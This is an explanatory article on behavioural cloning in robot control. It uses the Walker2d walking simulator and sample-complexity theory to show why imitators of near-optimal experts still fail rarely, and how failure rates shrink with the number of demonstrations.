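# Rare failures in behavioural cloning: why an imitator of a near-optimal expert still fails, and how many demonstrations it takes to fix

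## What are behavioural cloning and a rare failure?

Behavioural cloning trains a controller for a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body to imitate an expert, which may be a person or an existing program that already does the task well. Engineers record the situation and the expert's action at each moment, then fit a model, usually a neural network, to predict the action from the situation. This is a form of imitation learning, the family of techniques that transfer a skill by example. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) present it alongside the other main branch, inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers a reward from the demonstrations and then searches for behaviour that maximises it. Behavioural cloning doesn't use a reward and needs only ordinary supervised learning.

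Behavioural cloning is several decades old. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that ALVINN, a network with five hidden units, steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990 after about five minutes of training on a person's driving. Much larger networks now learn walking, grasping and driving in the same way. Their average scores often come close to the expert's after a modest number of recordings, but a small share of runs still ends in a fall, a dropped object or a crash.

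### A simulated walker

Walker2d is a standard test problem in which a flat, two-legged figure has to walk to the right without falling over. The *Walker2D* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, describes the figure as seven body parts connected by six hinges. The state is a list of 17 numbers describing the figure at one instant: the height and angle of the torso, the six joint angles, and nine velocities. An action is a list of six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. The simulator applies the torques, advances the physics by 0.008 seconds and returns the next state. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability distribution over actions.

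A rollout is one run of a policy in the simulator. Its horizon, H, is the number of steps it lasts if the figure doesn't fall; the default is 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of walking. Each rollout starts with the figure upright and nearly still, plus small random offsets, so two rollouts of the same policy differ slightly from the start. A fall occurs when the torso leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres in height or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees) in either direction, and it ends the rollout early.

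At every step, the walker earns one point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. The return is the total over the rollout. It varies from run to run, so comparisons use the expected return J, the mean over many runs. A demonstration records the states and actions of one expert rollout, but not the rewards. With H steps each, n demonstrations contain nH state-action pairs. The imitator is the policy learned from those pairs, and its regret is J(expert) − J(imitator).

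Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, used this walker to study how regret depends on n and H. They trained the expert, a small network, by trial and error for 500,000 steps, then made it deterministic by always taking the mean of its action distribution. The imitator had the same architecture but started from new random weights, so some setting of its weights was known to match the expert well. They varied H from 50 to 500 steps (0.4 to 4 seconds of walking).

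### What the training minimises

Training adjusts the network's parameters to make a loss small on the recorded pairs. Write x for a recorded state and a for the action the expert took there. When the policy outputs a single action π(x), the usual loss is the squared error,

‖π(x) − a‖²,

which for the walker adds up six squared differences in torque. When the policy outputs a probability distribution, the usual choice is the log loss,

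−log π(a | x),

which is small when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. In both cases the training algorithm averages over all nH pairs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the same division: log loss for probabilistic policies, regression losses for deterministic ones.

Log loss and squared error are closely related. Suppose the policy outputs a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ(x) and a fixed spread σ in each of the six torques. Then the log loss equals ‖μ(x) − a‖² / 2σ² plus a constant, so the same network minimises both losses. They are no longer equivalent if the network can also choose the spread separately for each state. On Walker2d, Foster and colleagues found that the two losses led to similar performance, and they suggest this Gaussian connection as one explanation. They also found that, within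 a single training run, log loss on held-out demonstrations tracked reward, whereas training with squared error produced a cluster of policies with roughly equal held-out loss but quite different rewards.

Neither loss has a term for states the expert did not visit. Two networks that give identical torques on every recorded state have equal training losses, even if one steadies the walker and the other tips it over when the torso tilts further than it ever did in the recordings. In a rollout, the imitator's own actions determine which states come next, and small errors can carry it into states that the demonstrations rarely contain. Gao and colleagues therefore warn that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control.

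### Action error, return and failure probability

On-expert error is the imitator's average action error on states the expert visits. An engineer can compute it from held-out demonstrations without running the imitator. The term comes from *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), which uses squared error summed over the trajectory. The paper distinguishes it from trajectory error, which is computed by starting the expert and the imitator from the same state, letting each run on its own, and adding up the squared distances between their states and actions. The paper caps each step's contribution at 1 because the two trajectories may, on rare occasions, separate without limit.

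Measuring an imitator's average return or failure probability requires rollouts. Failure probability is the share of rollouts that end in a defined catastrophic event. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) formally defines it as the expected value of an indicator that is 1 if the run contains the event and 0 otherwise. In the paper's experiments with a simulated humanoid, the event is the head dropping below a fixed height. The expectation is taken over the starting conditions and any randomness in the policy and the environment, so a failure probability is always specific to a particular distribution of starting conditions.

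The probability of failure also depends on the horizon, or the length of the run. Suppose a walker following a fixed policy has a constant 1 in 100,000 chance of falling at each step. Its chance of falling is about 1% over 1,000 steps and about 9.5% over 10,000, so a quoted failure rate means little without the length of the run.

Imitators with the same small on-expert error can have different probabilities of failure. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) explains that the same deviation from the expert's action may be easy to recover from in one state and lead to failure in another. For a walker, a slightly wrong ankle torque probably matters less while the foot is in the air than when it lands and has to take the body's weight. An average over all recorded states counts the two errors equally, so if the sensitive states are a small part of the data, a network can do badly on them and still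 have a low loss.

### How little a fall moves the average

Suppose that a failed run earns nothing and that every other run matches the expert's return. If p is the probability of failure, then J(imitator) = (1 − p) × J(expert), and the regret is p × J(expert).

| Failure probability | Average return, as a share of the expert's | Falls in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 99% | 100 |
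| 0.1% | 99.9% | 10 |

The third row has 90% fewer falls than the second, but its average return is less than one percentage point higher. A chart of return against training data would look flat by that point.

Average return is harder to interpret with real rewards, because a run that fails late has already earned most of its points. If a fraction p of runs fail and each keeps a fraction k of a normal return, the imitator's share of the expert's return is 1 − p(1 − k). Policies that fail at different rates can therefore have the same average return, however precisely it is measured. A Walker2d policy that falls in 1% of runs, always around step 900 of 1,000, keeps roughly 90% of the return in those runs and so scores about 99.9% overall. A policy that falls in 0.1% of runs, always at the very beginning, also scores about 99.9%, as does one that never falls but earns a thousandth less at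 every step.

The table treats a fall as the loss of one run's reward, which is reasonable for a simulated stick figure. Other failures do far more harm. Uesato and colleagues consider a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, so driving is a net loss if the chance of such an accident is above 1 in 100 million per mile. A reward function with a penalty that large would make rare failures show up in the average return, but the usual benchmark rewards have no such penalty. In the simplified example above, if each fall subtracted as much reward as 100 good runs earn, a failure rate of 1% would push the average return just below zero.

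Experiments also show that a controller can have a high average return and still fail on rare occasions, though the clearest examples come from controllers that learned by practice in a simulator rather than by cloning. *BlinkMimic* (2026) describes a humanoid that learns to follow a library of recorded motion clips. After its mean return had reached the target, a few clips still failed at a few places. The paper divides the clips into one-second segments and notes that, when failures are rare, the expected number of failed clips is approximately the sum of the segments' failure probabilities. A handful of bad segments can therefore account for most of the remaining failures. In a more extreme case, one of the humanoid agents that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Under the all-or-nothing rule, this lowers the average return by less than a thousandth of one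 percent.

### What a near-optimal expert does and does not supply

An expert is near-optimal when its expected return is close to the best any policy could achieve. The imitator's shortfall from that best return is the expert's shortfall plus the regret, so if both are small, the imitator performs well on average.

The table's arithmetic also applies to the expert. An expert with 99% of the best possible return may be a slightly slow walker that never falls, or an otherwise perfect walker that falls in one run out of a hundred. Foster and colleagues measure regret against the expert, which they allow to be any policy and do not assume to be optimal. Zero regret therefore means matching the expert, and an exact copy falls as often as the expert does. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that demonstrations are often imperfect and that even perfect imitation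 reproduces their faults.

Plain cloning is therefore not expected to fail less often than the expert, whose failure rate we call q. An imperfect copy may still avoid some of the expert's falls by luck, or because fitting an average action smooths out an occasional random slip, but the training loss does not favour this. More demonstrations can be expected to remove only the imitator's excess failure rate, p − q. If the expert falls in 0.1% of runs and the imitator in 1%, nine tenths of the imitator's falls are excess. If the expert falls in 1% and the imitator in 1.1%, hardly any are, and a better expert is needed to reduce falls substantially.

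The more skilled the expert, the fewer examples its demonstrations contain of recovering from mistakes. Pomerleau had already met this problem with ALVINN. A person driving normally keeps to the centre of the road, so the network gets no examples of steering back from the edge, yet it will sometimes stray there when it drives. Zhang and colleagues assume an expert that would recover if something pushed it off course. They observe that the directions in which errors grow most easily may still be missing from its normal, optimal runs, so the recordings may not show it recovering.

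Recent robot projects report the same shortage. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, a 2026 entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, found that a single failed grasp ended many episodes and that the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries. *RaC* (2025), a study of long robot tasks, argues that collecting more full expert demonstrations adds mostly optimal trajectories and little data from failure states. Both papers concern object handling, where a missed grasp is easy to recognise. In walking, the equivalent may be a stumble lasting a few hundredths of a second.

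Most of the theory of imitation learning concerns regret, and a small change of reward connects it to these failure rates. If the walker earns one point for finishing its run without a fall and nothing otherwise, its expected return is the probability of staying upright, and the regret is exactly p − q. The remaining questions are what causes this excess and how quickly it shrinks as the number of demonstrations n increases. The cause could be situations missing from the demonstrations, small errors that grow during a run, or flaws left by the training process. A longer horizon H could help by supplying more data or hurt by allowing more time to fall.

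## How many demonstrations does a given failure rate require?

If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, a short proof shows that the imitator's excess failure rate is at most a constant divided by n, the number of demonstrations. The constant grows with the number of candidate policies that the training algorithm chooses from. The proof assumes realizability, meaning that one of those candidates is the expert itself. It also assumes that the demonstrations are independent and start from the same distribution of states as the imitator's later runs.

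### Candidates that match every demonstration

A controller that chooses one of two actions in each of 20 situations can do so in 2^20 ways, or about a million. Each way is a candidate policy. The set of candidates is the policy class Π, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. Training means finding a candidate that reproduces every action in the n demonstrations. At least one exists, because the expert is in the class. Often there are many, and the algorithm may return any of them.

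A bad candidate may match the recordings by luck. Its trajectory-level disagreement is the probability that, along a new expert trajectory, its action would differ from the expert's at least once. Suppose this probability is more than ε. Then the candidate matches one random demonstration with probability below 1 − ε, and it matches all n with probability below

(1 − ε)^n ≤ exp(−εn).

The class contains at most |Π| such candidates. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any bad candidate matches all n demonstrations is below |Π| exp(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

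ε = log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every candidate that matches all the demonstrations has a trajectory-level disagreement of at most log(|Π|/δ)/n. The number δ has nothing to do with falls. It is the chance of drawing such an unlucky set of demonstrations that a bad candidate gets through.

To get from disagreement to falls, imagine the expert and the imitator running side by side, from the same starting state and with the same random disturbances. As long as their actions agree, they stay in the same state. They can only separate in a run where they disagree at least once, and such a run costs at most R, the range of the total reward. The regret is therefore at most R times the disagreement. If the only reward is one point for a run without a fall, R is 1 and the regret is the excess failure rate p − q, so

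p − q ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n.

This is pessimistic, because it treats every run with a disagreement as a fall. Many disagreements do no harm.

### The price of a tenfold reduction

With 2^20 candidates and δ = 0.01, log(|Π|/δ) is about 18.5. The table shows what the bound guarantees for these values. The last column assumes that the expert never falls and that a failed run earns no reward.

| Demonstrations | Failure rate at most | Average return, as a share of the expert's |
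|---|---|---|
| 185 | 10% | at least 90% |
| 1,850 | 1% | at least 99% |
| 18,500 | 0.1% | at least 99.9% |

Each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten times as many demonstrations. The first 185 bring the imitator to 90% of the expert's return, the next 1,665 add nine percentage points, and the 16,650 after that add less than one. The failure rate is proportional to 1/n throughout, where n is the number of demonstrations, so a single curve can produce both the fast early rise in average return and the slow decline in the remaining failures.

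The other two quantities in the formula affect the requirement much less because they are inside a logarithm. For a 1% failure rate, reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% raises the requirement from about 1,850 demonstrations to about 2,310. Squaring the number of candidates instead, from 2^20 to 2^40, raises it from about 1,850 to about 3,230.

### Log loss and whole trajectories

The counting argument needs candidates that either match a recording or don't. A network trained with log loss gives some probability to many actions, so a single demonstration rarely rules a setting of its weights out completely. Foster and colleagues extend the 1/n result to such policies. They start from the probability that a policy π produces a given trajectory, which is a product:

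P(first state) × P(next state | state, action) × … × π(action | state) × …

The environment's factors are the same for every candidate policy, so the algorithm minimises the summed log loss by picking the policy that makes the whole recorded trajectories most likely. This is maximum likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method, with each demonstration as one data point.

The standard guarantee for the method uses the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q over trajectories, it is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all trajectories, which is 0 if P and Q are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's distribution over trajectories and the expert's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

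When the expert is deterministic, this distance and the trajectory-level disagreement are nearly the same thing. Suppose that the expert always produces one particular trajectory and the imitator reproduces it in 99% of runs. The disagreement is 0.01, and the squared distance is 2 − 2√0.99, or about 0.01. Foster and colleagues prove that, in general, the squared distance is at least a quarter of the disagreement and at most twice as large. They conclude that

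regret ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

For the class of 2^20 candidates, this gives about 1,530, 15,300 and 153,000 demonstrations for the three rows of the table. These are roughly eight times the elementary figures, but both sets grow tenfold from one row to the next.

Earlier analyses of cloning gave a bound that was worse by a factor of H, the number of steps, because they used the average error per step on the expert's states. That average is also at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, but turning it into regret multiplies it by RH, because one early mistake may carry the imitator into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where it may go wrong at every later step. For a walk of 1,000 steps, the extra factor would raise the number of demonstrations needed from 1,850 to 1.85 million.

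The trajectory-level distance avoids this factor because it is symmetric. Until their first disagreement, the expert and the imitator visit the same states and take the same actions, so that disagreement comes at the same moment whichever of them controls the walker. The probability of at least one disagreement is therefore the same too, and a guarantee about the expert's runs also applies to the imitator's. The bound counts the whole run as lost at the first disagreement, so it holds even if the imitator never recovers from a mistake.

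The extra factor of H came from combining two worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose an imitator errs on average at one step in 100,000, in runs of 1,000 steps. If the errors are spread out, one to a run, they affect 1% of runs, and a few hundred demonstrations will probably reveal one. If the errors cluster, filling every step of the runs they affect, they are easy to miss, but they affect only one run in 100,000. The older argument assumed errors as hard to detect as the clustered ones and as harmful as the spread-out ones.

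The horizon can still matter in two ways. If the reward is one point per step, R equals H, and the regret, measured in points, grows with the length of the run. If the engineer fits a separate policy for every time step, log|Π| is proportional to H. Using a single network at every step, as in the walker, avoids the second problem.

Continuous actions are a more serious problem. A torque is a real number, so a deterministic imitator's torque will almost never exactly equal the expert's, and the two will disagree close to 100% of the time however good the imitator is. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that neither log loss nor a count of exact matches can handle a deterministic expert with continuous actions in a deterministic environment. The theorems apply to the walker only if its torques are rounded to a grid or the policies are random. Otherwise, a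 proof has to track how small errors change during a run.

### A situation that no demonstration contains

No algorithm can improve on 1/n in general, because a set of n demonstrations may leave something out. Suppose that a fraction p of runs contains a particular situation, such as a patch of ice, and that the imitator handles it correctly only if it has seen the expert do so. All n demonstrations miss the situation with probability (1 − p)^n. If a miss always leads to a fall there, the expected failure rate is

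p(1 − p)^n.

A situation contributes little if it is very common, because some demonstration almost certainly contains it, or very rare, because the imitator hardly ever meets it. The expression is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is close to 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. The worst situation for a dataset is therefore one expected to appear in it about once. The next table gives the expected number of falls per million runs for three such situations.

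| Demonstrations | Situation in 1% of runs | In 0.1% of runs | In 0.01% of runs | Worst possible frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,660 | 905 | 99 | about 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 368 | 90 | about 370 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.05 | 37 | about 37 |

Only the last column falls as 1/n. The contribution of any single situation hardly changes until n reaches about 1/p, and then it drops exponentially. The 1/n rate describes the worst problem for each n. A single task can follow that rate over a long range of n only if it contains many rare situations of different frequencies.

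Foster and colleagues build their lower bound on the same idea. Their example has two states and two actions. A run starts in the rare state with probability 1/(56n) and stays in its starting state for all H steps. The class contains two policies, one of which is the expert. They act alike in the common state and differently in the rare one, where each step earns a point if the action matches the expert's. More than 98% of datasets contain no run from the rare state, and the algorithm cannot tell from these which policy is the expert. Every algorithm has an expected regret of at least H/(448n) for at least one of the two choices of expert.

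In this example, an imitator that takes a wrong action loses a single point and can still score on the next step. Errors do not compound, so the loss comes entirely from missing information.

The bound also holds if the algorithm can run its own policies and ask the expert what it would do in every state they reach. DAgger, the best-known method of this kind, retrains on the expert's answers. These answers don't help in the example, because no action leads to the rare state, so the algorithm sees it only when a run starts there.

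Foster and colleagues also construct an exception. They add a third state, which the expert never enters, but where its action would show which of the two policies it follows. An algorithm that deliberately visits this state and queries the expert there can identify the expert's policy within a few runs, however rare the rare state is. DAgger gains nothing from the extra state, since neither candidate policy ever goes there. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived. A practical counterpart might be a test track where engineers can produce ice on demand.

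### Experts that act at random

A person never performs a task the same way twice, and many trained policies sample their actions. With such experts, trajectory-level disagreement is no longer useful, because even a perfect copy of the expert will often sample a different action. Maximum likelihood still guarantees that the squared Hellinger distance falls as 1/n, but a small squared distance no longer guarantees an equally small regret.

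If an expert goes left in 50.5% of runs and its imitator does so in 49.5%, their probabilities differ by 0.01, but the squared Hellinger distance between them is only 0.0001, the square of that difference. If the expert is deterministic and the imitator departs from it in 1% of runs, the squared distance is about 0.01. A bound of c/n on the squared distance therefore limits the error to about c/n when the expert is deterministic, but only to √(c/n) when the expert goes left or right with nearly equal probability. In the second case, halving the limit on the error takes four times as many demonstrations, just as halving the margin of error in an opinion poll takes four times as many people.

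For random experts, Foster and colleagues prove a bound with two terms. Up to constants, it is

regret ≤ √(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(n) × log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The variance σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its expected future reward. At each step, the expected future reward after the action the expert draws can differ from the average over all the actions it might have drawn. The variance is the expected sum of the squares of these differences over the run. If the expert is deterministic, σ² = 0 and only the 1/n term remains, with an extra factor of log(n). In general, σ² is at most the variance of the expert's return.

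If σ² is large, the first term dominates, and cutting the regret tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this in general, even one that can query the expert. In their example, the expert repeatedly tosses a slightly biased coin, and the algorithm has to estimate the bias.

For a near-optimal expert, σ² is small. If a run scores one point when it has no fall and zero otherwise, the variance of the expert's return is q(1 − q), where q is the expert's failure rate, so σ² is at most q. An expert that never falls has σ² = 0, however much its steps vary from run to run. σ² is also zero if every action the expert might draw is equally good, because the random choice then doesn't change its expected return. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* likewise connects the slow rate with suboptimal experts.

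The next table uses this limit on σ² in the two-term bound, again with log(|Π|/δ) = 18.5. It is only an illustration, since it omits the constants and the log(n) factor and uses whichever term requires more data.

| Expert's own failure rate | Demonstrations for an excess of 1% | For 0.1% | For 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,850 | 18,500 | 185,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,850 | 18,500 | 1,850,000 |
| 1% | 1,850 | 185,000 | 18,500,000 |

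The imitator's excess failure rate shrinks at the fast rate until it is about as large as the expert's own failure rate, and at the slow rate after that. By then, at least half of the imitator's falls are ones the expert would have had too. Cutting the remaining excess tenfold would require a hundred times as much data and would barely halve the total number of falls.

Rajaraman and colleagues had earlier found a 1/n rate, even for random experts, in problems with few states and actions. Foster and colleagues explain that this rate is for regret averaged over many possible datasets, and that it depends on an unbiased estimate of the expert, whose errors cancel in the average. But an engineer deploys one imitator trained on one dataset, and its error can still be of order 1/√n.

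All of these bounds compare the imitator with the expert as it is, including its slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the imitator to perform as well as the expert would without noise. In this setting, the expert takes its intended action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws one from a noise distribution. Once η is larger than about 1/H, or one slip per demonstration, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows exponentially with H, even if the algorithm is given both η and the noise distribution.

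If 1% of the expert's actions are slips and a run lasts 1,000 steps, only about one recording in 23,000 has no slips. A walker's recordings probably stay useful after a slip if the expert regains its balance, so the worst case may be far from typical. Sriraman and colleagues' method queries the noisy expert in states that the imitator itself reaches, and the number of runs it needs grows only polynomially with H. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is moderate, that number is inversely proportional to the target regret and doesn't depend on H. In their experiments on addition and school mathematics problems, querying also helped greatly when the expert was noisy, but it made little difference when the expert was clean.

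### When the class does not contain the expert

Realizability fails if no setting of the network's weights reproduces the expert. The network may be too small, or the expert may use information that the imitator lacks. Sriraman and colleagues mention a human demonstrator with richer senses than the robot. If the person slows down on hearing a motor strain and the robot has no microphone, no number of recordings will teach the robot when to slow down.

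The bound then gains a term that doesn't depend on n. Suppose this term adds 1 percentage point to the failure rates in the first table. The guaranteed rate is then 11% after 185 demonstrations, 2% after 1,850, 1.1% after 18,500 and 1.01% after 185,000. The curve falls roughly as 1/n at first and then becomes almost flat, so an engineer with few demonstrations could easily mistake it for a 1/n curve.

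The size of the floor depends on how one measures the mismatch, and Foster and colleagues give two versions. The first uses the fraction of steps, ε₀, in which the best policy in the class differs from the expert. Cloning that minimises the number of mismatches then has a floor of up to RHε₀, so the factor of H returns. A policy that is wrong in one step in 100,000 could fail in 1% of runs of 1,000 steps.

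The second version has a floor without the factor of H, but it uses a stricter measure that compares whole trajectories, so the dependence on H moves into the mismatch itself. For a deterministic expert, the measure depends on the probability that a policy gives to the expert's complete sequence of actions. A policy that gives 99.999% to the right action at every step gives about 99% to a sequence of 1,000 steps, which is a small mismatch. A policy that gives zero probability to the expert's action in some state the expert visits has an infinite mismatch, even if that state is very rare.

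*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines whether a better algorithm could remove the factor of H by which the learned policy's error may exceed that of the best policy in the class. An algorithm with unlimited computing time can keep this factor well below H, but no efficient algorithm can do substantially better than order H. Part of the proof rests on a standard assumption from cryptography. A larger network or an additional sensor can lower the error floor caused by misspecification, but more demonstrations cannot.

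### Why the bounds give a slope and not a count

The figure of 1,850 demonstrations for a 1% failure rate applies to a class of 2^20 policies. No comparable figure exists for a real network, because nobody knows the effective size of its policy class. Taking the formula literally gives absurdly large numbers. A walker policy with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,700 parameters. If each is stored in 32 bits, the class contains at most about 2^182,000 policies, and the elementary bound gives more than 12 million demonstrations for a 1% failure rate, whereas Foster and colleagues used hundreds in their Walker2d experiments.

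Foster and colleagues use a more refined measure of a class's size. They replace the number of policies with a covering number, the number of representative policies needed so that every policy in the class is close to one of them. For a simple family of policies with d adjustable parameters, the squared Hellinger distance is then of order d/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Large networks often learn from far fewer examples than they have parameters, so this bound is probably also much too pessimistic for them. The proofs also leave a wide gap between the number of demonstrations shown to be sufficient and the number shown to be necessary. With two candidate policies and δ = 0.01, the elementary upper bound on the excess failure rate is 5.3/n, while the lower bound, rescaled to a total reward of 1, is about 0.002/n.

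Theory published since 2024 has not improved how the number of demonstrations scales with the error in the general problem. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare the known results by the number of demonstrations needed for a regret of ε. Matching upper and lower bounds show that this number scales as 1/ε for deterministic experts and σ²/ε² for random ones. Their own method also lets the imitator practise in the environment, without seeing rewards, and trains it to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the demonstrations. It still needs σ²/ε² demonstrations, and they prove that methods of this kind cannot do better in general. Practice does change the constant, which depends on the number of possible reward functions instead of the number of policies. This can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations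 needed if the task has a simple goal but requires complicated behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations, can also achieve a 1/n rate. Earlier guarantees for it were of order 1/√n. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improves this to 1/n for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The paper measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of whole trajectories, which is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance. If no reward in the class explains the expert, the 1/n rate applies only to the error above that of the best available reward, so here too some error remains however many demonstrations there are. The paper describes the statistical picture for behavioural cloning as "fairly complete".

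The 1/n slope is still useful for planning if the engineer measures the constant instead of deriving it. Suppose an imitator trained on 250 demonstrations has an excess failure rate of 4%. Extrapolating at 1/n gives 0.4% for 2,500 demonstrations and 0.04% for 25,000. If the measured rate at 2,500 is nearer 1.3%, the curve is following 1/√n, possibly because the expert's random choices sometimes cause falls. If the rate is still close to 4%, the network may be unable to represent the expert, or training may be adding errors. A rate far below 0.4% would suggest that the demonstrations now cover most of the situations that used to cause falls.

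## Why do rare situations stay unlearned when the average is already good?

A walking robot trained on 1,000 demonstrations may fall on a patch of ice for any of three reasons. The recordings may contain no ice. Ice may appear in three recordings, but only in a few dozen of a million state-action pairs, which had little effect on the network. Or the recordings may show the expert crossing ice many times without slipping, so when the imitator slips slightly and tilts to an angle the expert never reaches, it has no example of how to recover.

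| Cause | How often the expert meets it | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen situation | Rarely, and never in the recordings | They eventually include it |
| Under-represented situation | Rarely, with a few recorded examples | They add examples |
| Off-expert state | Practically never | Little or none |

### Unseen situations and missing mass

Missing mass is the total probability of situations absent from the dataset. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses it to bound the error of cloning in problems with a finite set of states. The paper's cloner copies a deterministic expert in every state in the demonstrations and may do anything elsewhere. It can therefore err only in missing states, so its error rate on the expert's states is at most the missing mass.

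A single situation, such as the patch of ice discussed earlier, contributes at most 1/(en) to the missing mass on average. Adding this up over all |S| situations gives

expected missing mass ≤ |S| / (en).

Berend and Kontorovich prove this bound in *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011). Rajaraman and colleagues use a slightly larger constant, 4/9 instead of 1/e (about 0.37). If every run presents one of 1,000 situations, 10,000 demonstrations bring the expected missing mass to 3.7% or less. Guaranteeing that it is below 1% takes about 36,800 demonstrations.

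The bound holds for any probabilities, but the worst case is rather unusual. In this example, it has one situation that occurs in 90% of runs and 999 equally rare ones that share the other 10%. If all 1,000 situations were equally likely, 10,000 demonstrations would leave only about 0.005% uncovered.

A real run passes through many states. Rajaraman and colleagues let the policy differ from step to step, so the demonstrations have to cover the states at each step separately. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, their bound on the regret is of order |S|H²/n. One factor of H comes from the range of the total reward, and the other from the number of steps at which the imitator may meet an uncovered state. The bound based on the number of policies also grows as H² when each step has its own policy.

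They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during its own runs. In their example, the expert's action always leads to a freshly drawn state, many states have probability 1/(n + 1), and any wrong action leads to a dead end with no further reward.

### Estimating the missing mass from the data

Engineers rarely know the number of situations or their probabilities, but they can estimate the missing mass from the demonstrations. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher, is

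(number of situations that occur exactly once) / n.

The estimate works because a situation that occurs only once would be new to a dataset made of the other n − 1 demonstrations. The estimate is the share of demonstrations for which this is true, so its expected value is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 demonstrations. If 120 situations occur once each in 10,000 demonstrations, about 1.2% of future runs will bring a new situation.

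The share of probability that lies in rarely seen situations depends on how finely situations are divided. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from body-worn motion sensors into states. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 states, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each refinement, more of the probability lay in states with too few examples. Under a still finer division, about 95% of it was in states with fewer than five. For cloning, a sensible division separates situations that call for different actions and ignores differences that don't affect the action, such as the colour of the floor.

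The estimate also assumes that the demonstrations are independent samples of the conditions the robot will work in. Gao and colleagues distinguish diversity across environments and objects from repeated demonstrations under the same conditions. If a hundred recordings in one kitchen contain no situation that occurs only once, the estimate is zero, but it does not apply to other kitchens.

The estimate is rough when the count is small. A count of 120 has a typical random error of about 11, or 9%, but a count of two could easily have been zero or five. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) shows that the relative error shrinks to zero as n grows if the probabilities follow a power law. The error need not shrink if the probabilities fall much faster. For example, when each situation is half as likely as the one before, the expected number that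 occur exactly once stays near 1.4 however many demonstrations there are. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator avoids this problem for all distributions.

An engineer may also check the estimate after every batch and stop collecting as soon as it looks low enough. A confidence limit calculated for one fixed n is then invalid, because each check is another chance to get an unusually low value. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit that holds at every sample size simultaneously. The limit was developed for unseen kinds of failure in AI agents, and on recordings of coding agents it was tighter than a Good–Turing limit with a simple correction for repeated checks. The same mathematics applies to any stream of independent samples, including demonstrations.

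### When the tail is slower than 1/n

Suppose that the i-th most common situation has probability proportional to i^(−a), where a is greater than 1. After n demonstrations, the data contain most situations with a probability above 1/n and few of the rarer ones. The boundary lies at a rank of about n^(1/a). The situations beyond rank k have a total probability proportional to k^(−(a − 1)), so substituting n^(1/a) for k gives

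missing mass ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this rate for a learner that memorises its examples and fails on anything new. The exponent is always below 1, so the missing mass falls more slowly than 1/n. The next table shows an illustrative calculation for an unlimited number of situations.

| Demonstrations | Missing mass, a = 3 | a = 2 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
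| 100 | 2.0% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.42% | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.69% | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.22% | 2.0% |
| Extra data for a tenfold cut | 32 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

With a = 1.5, an imitator that fails in every unseen situation would still succeed in about 90% of runs after 1,000 demonstrations. Cutting its failure rate from 9.4% to 0.94% would take a million demonstrations.

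The bound |S|/(en) still holds if the number of situations is finite, but it may be useless. With a = 2 and a million situations, the bound is above 100% until n reaches about 368,000, when the actual missing mass is about 0.1%. Unlike the bound, the power law describes the missing mass for one fixed distribution as n grows.

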